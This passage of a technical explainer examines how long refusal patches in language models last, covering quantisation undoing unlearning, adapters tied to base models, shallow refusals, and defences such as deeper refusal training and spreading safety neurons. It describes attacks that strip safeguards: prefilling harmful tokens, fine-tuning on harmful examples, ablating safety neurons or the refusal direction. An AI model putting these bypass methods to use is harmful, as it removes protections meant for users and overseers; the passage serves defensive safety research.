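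The changes still follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They also restricted reinforcement learning to chosen weights. Training only the weights that dominate each matrix's strongest directions gave the worst results, while training small weights outside those directions closely followed full training. These experiments concern reasoning, so they don't show which weights to train for a refusal patch.

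The training data also affects the size of the change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8% of another 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged. In the formula, training on text the model would already write requires a small c. This may also partly explain why refusals in the model's own words reduced the safety tax.

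### Which changes survive rounding?

Larger changes have an advantage if someone later quantises the patched model. A simple scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s:

Q(w) = s · round(w / s), with s = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in a group of weights that share the same step. If that value is 0.128, the step is 0.128/128 = 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.128/8 = 0.016 at 4 bits. This is what happens to one weight in the group:

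| | Exact value | Stored at 8 bits | Stored at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| After a change of 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| After a change of 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

At 4 bits, the boundary between the two stored values is 0.056. Only the larger change crosses it, so the smaller one has no effect on this weight. A patch confined to fewer weights moves each of them further, so more of its changes should survive.

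Rounding doesn't always erase small changes, though. If the weight had started at 0.055, a change of 0.002 would have crossed the boundary and moved the stored value by 0.016, eight times as far as intended. If the weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, one in eight will cross, and the average change is still 0.002. So rounding makes a patch spread across many weights more erratic but doesn't cancel it on average. When a patch fails after rounding, it may be partly because these errors disturb a change that relied on many weights moving together.

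Unlearning provides the clearest evidence of such failures. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that remove chosen knowledge while trying to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. In one case, retention rose from 13% to about 89%. They attribute this to the methods' low learning rates, which are meant to avoid damaging the model but change the weights so little that the old and new values often round to the same number. Using higher learning rates on only the most influential parts of the model reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

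In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to make larger changes to the weights of Llama-2-7B. They trained the adapters at learning rates of 0.0001 or more, whereas unlearning typically uses 0.00001 or less, and merged them into the weights before rounding. They combined two methods of forgetting with two methods of protecting other knowledge. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the unwanted text to make it less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as a rejected answer. GDR continues ordinary training on the text to keep, and KLR penalises changes to the model's predictions on it.

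The table gives the results for removing the Harry Potter novels from a model while keeping its knowledge from a fan encyclopedia. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. Each arrow points from the score at 16-bit precision to the score at 4-bit precision.

| Method | Useful knowledge, full retraining | Useful knowledge, LoRA | Unwanted knowledge, full retraining | Unwanted knowledge, LoRA |
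|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA + GDR | 68.74 → 53.79 | 61.90 → 53.16 | 36.30 → 28.77 | 37.68 → 26.43 |
| GA + KLR | 62.14 → 44.13 | 62.19 → 50.30 | 34.62 → 23.64 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| NPO + GDR | 60.09 → 50.17 | 59.65 → 58.10 | 33.39 → 25.64 | 36.63 → 36.64 |
| NPO + KLR | 60.25 → 48.50 | 41.82 → 42.02 | 31.16 → 26.00 | 26.48 → 24.33 |

The best case for usefulness was NPO with GDR, where LoRA raised the 4-bit score from 50.17 to 58.10. But that model kept more of the unwanted knowledge (36.64 compared with 25.64), although it reproduced less of the novels word for word. With NPO and KLR, LoRA lowered the 4-bit usefulness score from 48.50 to 42.02. GA with KLR is the most convincing success because the LoRA version was more useful at 4 bits and answered none of the questions about the novels correctly.

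The failure that Zhang and colleagues found barely appeared in these experiments, so the results don't show that LoRA prevents it. In the fully retrained models, unwanted knowledge fell after 4-bit rounding in all four rows. Rounding made the models generally worse at answering questions, and even the original model's usefulness score dropped from 69.56 to 51.05. Abitante and colleagues also didn't measure how far the weights moved or how many rounded to a different value, so their explanation for LoRA's advantage remains untested.

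Ranjan and colleagues reported such a measure for their layer-selective method, published in September 2026. Their bin-change fraction is the share of edited weights whose rounded value differs before and after the patch. On Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, it was 0.7% for gradient ascent on the full model, 0.9% for NPO on the full model and 5.6% for the selected layers. The direction agrees with the calculation, since concentrating the patch made each change more likely to survive rounding. Even in the selected layers, more than 90% of the edited weights still rounded to their old values.

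The exact figures are doubtful. Ranjan and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moved by at least half a step, but a weight near a boundary can cross it with a smaller move, and only a full-step move is certain to cross one. They also report a median change of 1.18 times half a step in the selected layers. If that is right, more than half of the weights should have counted as changed, not 5.6%.

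A higher bin-change fraction didn't reliably mean better forgetting. After 4-bit rounding, unwanted memory in the layer-selective model rose from 1.24 to 2.44 on the 10-point scale. The remedy from Zhang and colleagues, combined with NPO, ended at 2.42 with a bin-change fraction of only 2.8%. The layer-selective model kept more useful knowledge, though, scoring 2.04 compared with 1.80.

All three rounding studies concern the removal of knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal patches. Unlearning has to suppress facts that the original weights still encode, whereas a refusal patch often strengthens a response that the model already gives to similar requests. That response might survive rounding better, or small rounding errors might be enough to make the model answer borderline requests again. The only way to find out is to test the patched model after quantisation.

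An adapter that stays separate from the quantised weights avoids this kind of loss. The software computes

output = Q(W)x + B(Ax)

with B and A at 16 bits. In the example above, the stored weight remains 0.048 and the adapter adds its full 0.002. Rounding still changes the model underneath, from 0.050 to 0.048 for this weight, so an engineer should train the adapter against the rounded weights, as with the HC1 chip and Q-resafe.

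## How long does a partial fix last?

An adapter that stays separate from the rounded weights keeps its exact values, but whoever runs the model can delete it. Removal is one of four ways to lose a fix. The vendor may also replace the base model with a version that the fix doesn't fit, someone may train the model again, or a user may find a prompt that gets the harmful answer without triggering the fix. New prompts threaten every kind of repair, including full retraining. The other three threats vary more:

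| Fix | Removal | New base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Delete the text | The text still fits, but its effect may change | The model may follow it less closely |
| Soft prompt, steering vector or separate adapter | Delete the file | Needs new training or measurements | May no longer match the weights |
| Filter that reads only text | Switch it off | Usually still works | No effect |
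| Merged adapter or edit to chosen weights | Go back to an older copy, or disable parts of the model | Developers have to repeat the repair | Can overwrite it |
| Full retraining | Same as for a merged adapter | Same | Same |

On a hosted service, only the operator can remove a fix. People who downloaded an open model before the fix still have the unpatched version.

### When the base model changes

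Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matches a range of operating systems, and developers must train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. Apple warns there of "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". An adapter takes up about 160 MB, so Apple advises keeping adapters on a server and sending each device only the compatible one.

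Apple's last adapter training toolkit works with version 26 of the operating systems but not with version 27 or later. A developer who asked about an update in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple pointed developers to a new framework called Core AI. Most adapters presumably taught the model a skill, but Apple also lists keeping to a policy as a reason to train one. A developer who relied on an adapter for safety would need to rebuild that protection some other way.

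An adapter depends on its base model because its update, BA, corrects one particular weight matrix, W. If a new model has matrices of the same size, the old adapter could load without an error. But the new model may represent the same request with different activations, so the adapter could respond to the wrong features. Soft prompts, steering vectors and classifiers that read activations have the same weakness.

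Even a repair made by full retraining carries over to a successor model only if developers include the relevant data or rewards in its training. OpenAI corrected the goblin habit too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training.

### Shallow refusal

Many refusals are shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training. On harmful answers, the chat models' next-token probabilities differed from the base versions' far more over the first few tokens than later on.

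A refusing start is often enough to make even a base model safe. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, but to only 2.1% when the software made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed in ordinary tests just by making such openings likely. In symbols, the probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

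where h₁ is its first token. Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, which looks safe. If an attacker can supply the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful openings, so training rarely penalises what would follow them.

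Llama-2-7B-Chat's developers could change every weight, yet the model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time when an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens. To teach it to refuse even after a harmful start, Qi and colleagues trained it further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched to a refusal. They also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary requests, to keep those answers unchanged. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the success rate of the GCG attack on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

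### What later research changed

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding, explained it further and shown that deeper refusals aren't enough. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model's tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. After "I cannot help with", even a base model can predict much of the rest of a refusal. Training changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the score of a token at 0.99 changes about a hundredth as much as that of a very unlikely token.

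They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of those probabilities stays below

C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2C. But the later tokens they measured had probabilities of around 0.5, which makes the limit C, too loose to show any weakening. They accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation, that early tokens get more of the training signal because they influence the prediction of every token after them.

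Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when harmful text appears in the middle of a refusal. Ten harmful tokens were often enough to turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long refusal. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and measured attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent:

| Further training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
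|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from harm inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. The method from Qi and colleagues helped most against the attack it was designed for, and less when the harmful text came later. For the last row, the model was trained at whichever of 32 random positions it was most likely to continue the harmful text from. A partial fix trained only on complete refusals probably leaves the model vulnerable in the same way, whichever weights it changes.

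A model with such a gap may still recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) showed that a model could start refusing again partway through a harmful answer when the marker that opens the assistant's turn was repeated. The activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer. An operator who controls the serving software could use these results without changing any weights.

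*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision that determines how it answers. The safety decision still comes early, but no longer in the refusal's opening words. Training changes the model's predictions mostly during the assessment, not at the first few tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow refusal comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

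### Does a fix survive more training?

Qi and colleagues tested this directly. They trained two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with the deeper refusals and one without, on ordinary tasks and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI as a percentage. They repeated the training with a gradual start, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten steps.

| Later training | Original | Deeper refusals | Original, gradual start | Deeper refusals, gradual start |
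|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 89.4 | 51.5 |

The patch survived harmless training well, but a gradual start protected the unpatched model almost as much on summaries and queries. The gradual start did not hurt performance on the summary task, where the model scored 51.9 with it and 51.7 without it. Most of the damage happens in the first few steps. In a run on summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect this is because the chat model tends to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the task data starts directly with the answer. The first steps therefore change the opening tokens sharply, which disrupts refusals too.

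A provider that controls the later training can also restrict it directly. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's training signal by

w = 2σ( β · log(π₀ / π) )

Here π₀ is the token's probability under the model before customisation, π is its probability now, and β sets how strictly training keeps the model close to its earlier version. If the probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, w is 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. The experiments used strict values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Combined with a gradual start, this reduced the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. Without the gradual start, the restriction had no effect on the summary task, where the attack success rate was 23.1%. *RefusalGuard*, which also limits later training, kept attack success near zero after training on harmful data that raised it above 70% with ordinary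 LoRA. Neither method helps if someone else trains the model without it.

Harmless training doesn't always weaken refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one test in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before customisation and 95% after ordinary LoRA training. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks on the LoRA-trained models succeeded at least 94% of the time.

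These results don't show whether partial fixes last longer than full ones, because Qi and colleagues made their patch by full retraining. To test this, researchers would need to repair one copy of a model with an adapter and another with full retraining, put both through the same harmless training, and measure how much of each repair remains. None of these studies makes that comparison, and it appears to be missing from published research.

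The closest substitute for direct evidence is research on editing facts, which changes a few weights to replace, say, an outdated name. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models forget edited facts much more easily during later training than facts learned in pretraining. Freezing the edited layers reduced this forgetting. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later full retraining reduced the success of edits by 38.1% on average, and later LoRA training by 28.7%. Losses varied widely. The success rate of one set of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA training, while some edits to GPT2-XL worked slightly better after full retraining. A refusal patch may last longer than a new fact because it often strengthens something the model can already do, but that is a guess.

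A separate component is practical because the provider can reattach it after retraining. TRACE prepares its patch for this, but a provider would need to test an ordinary adapter on each retrained model.

### When refusal depends on a few neurons

Merging a fix into the weights keeps it from being simply deleted, but someone with open weights can still disable the parts of the model that produce refusals. Several studies have found that switching off a few percent of a model's MLP neurons removes most refusals and leaves other abilities largely intact. A neuron here means one of the intermediate numbers computed inside an MLP block, along with the weights that produce it.

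Suppose a model refuses when the contributions of its neurons add up to at least 5. If three neurons contribute 3 each and the rest contribute 1 in total, removing those three lowers the sum from 10 to 1, and the model stops refusing. If a hundred neurons contribute 0.1 each, removing any three only lowers the sum to 9.7. An attacker would have to remove more than half of them to stop the refusal, which would probably damage the model's other abilities.

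In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to spread refusal across more of the model. They identify the neurons that respond most differently to similar harmful and harmless prompts, freeze them, and switch off the most important fifth. They then use DPO to train the rest of the model, except the first and last layers, to prefer safe answers. The training data consists of 1,000 preference pairs plus some harmless examples. Every 200 steps they switch off another fifth, so by the end the model has to refuse without any of the original safety neurons. Finally, they switch those neurons back on.

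They then attacked each model in two separate ways, by finding its safety neurons again and removing them, and by removing its refusal direction. The first two result columns show how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third shows the average success rate across ten kinds of rewritten prompt.

| Model | Neurons removed | Refusal direction removed | Rewritten prompts | MMLU, change in points |
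|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% | −1.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% | −3.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% | +0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% | −0.37 |

Removing three times as many neurons raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Part of the gain comes from the extra safety training. On Gemma-2-2B, DPO without switching off any neurons reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the gradual method.

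Mask2Shield uses the same idea with a different schedule. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one. While the model learns to refuse the harmful prompt, the software sets its safety neurons to zero. On the harmless prompt, all neurons stay on, and the model learns to match a frozen copy of its original self:

L = 5 · L_refuse + 0.5 · L_KL

L_refuse is the usual loss on a refusal, and L_KL measures how far the model's harmless answers have moved from the original ones. The method can change every weight. It needs only 600 pairs, and most runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

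Ying and colleagues tested ten models, again finding the safety neurons afresh before each attack. Out of 313 attacks, the number that succeeded fell from 80–279 to 1–44, depending on the model. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy on GSM8K in the last column. The figures for ordinary preference training come from an earlier paper.

| Model | Original | Preference training | Mask2Shield | School maths, original → Mask2Shield |
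|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 22 | 7 | 63.9% → 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 35 | 73.6% → 79.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 | 33.2% → 26.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 142 | 1 | 78.2% → 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 44 | 79.2% → 79.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 273 | 128 | 1 | 90.2% → 88.3% |

On Gemma-7B, the method lowered the maths score by almost seven points and resisted the attack slightly less well than ordinary preference training did. The choice of neurons matters, because when Ying and colleagues repeated the training on three other models without the mask or with a random one, more than 100 attacks succeeded each time, compared with at most 7 when they used the right mask. Removing more neurons destroyed the model before it restored harmful answers. Llama-3.2-1B produced no meaningful text once the top 10% of neurons were gone.

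Both papers test over-refusal weakly. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found refusals on at most 4% of harmless XSTest prompts, but they had trained on other prompts from the same collection. Ying and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in answers to 100 maths problems, which don't resemble dangerous requests.

Neither paper tests whether the spread-out refusals survive further training. They might not, since even freezing the weights that matter most for refusals gave little protection in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

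### Could an adapter spread refusal out?

In principle, an engineer could switch off the safety neurons while training only an adapter to refuse. Mou and colleagues showed that adapters can block many jailbreaks with little loss of general ability, so an adapter may have enough capacity for this. But both spreading methods train nearly all the weights, and neither paper tests an adapter alone.

The main difficulty is that deleting a separate adapter restores the original model, whose refusals are still concentrated in a few neurons. Merging the adapter into the weights would prevent this, but only where the engineer can rewrite them. A very small adapter might also create a new weak point, because at rank 1 it can change each matrix's output along only one direction, which an attacker might find and remove as easily as the old refusal direction. A higher-rank adapter spread over many layers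 should help, but an engineer would have to test it by removing neurons and directions from the patched model.

On the HC1, spreading refusals within the adapter would be no defence against an attacker who replaces it.
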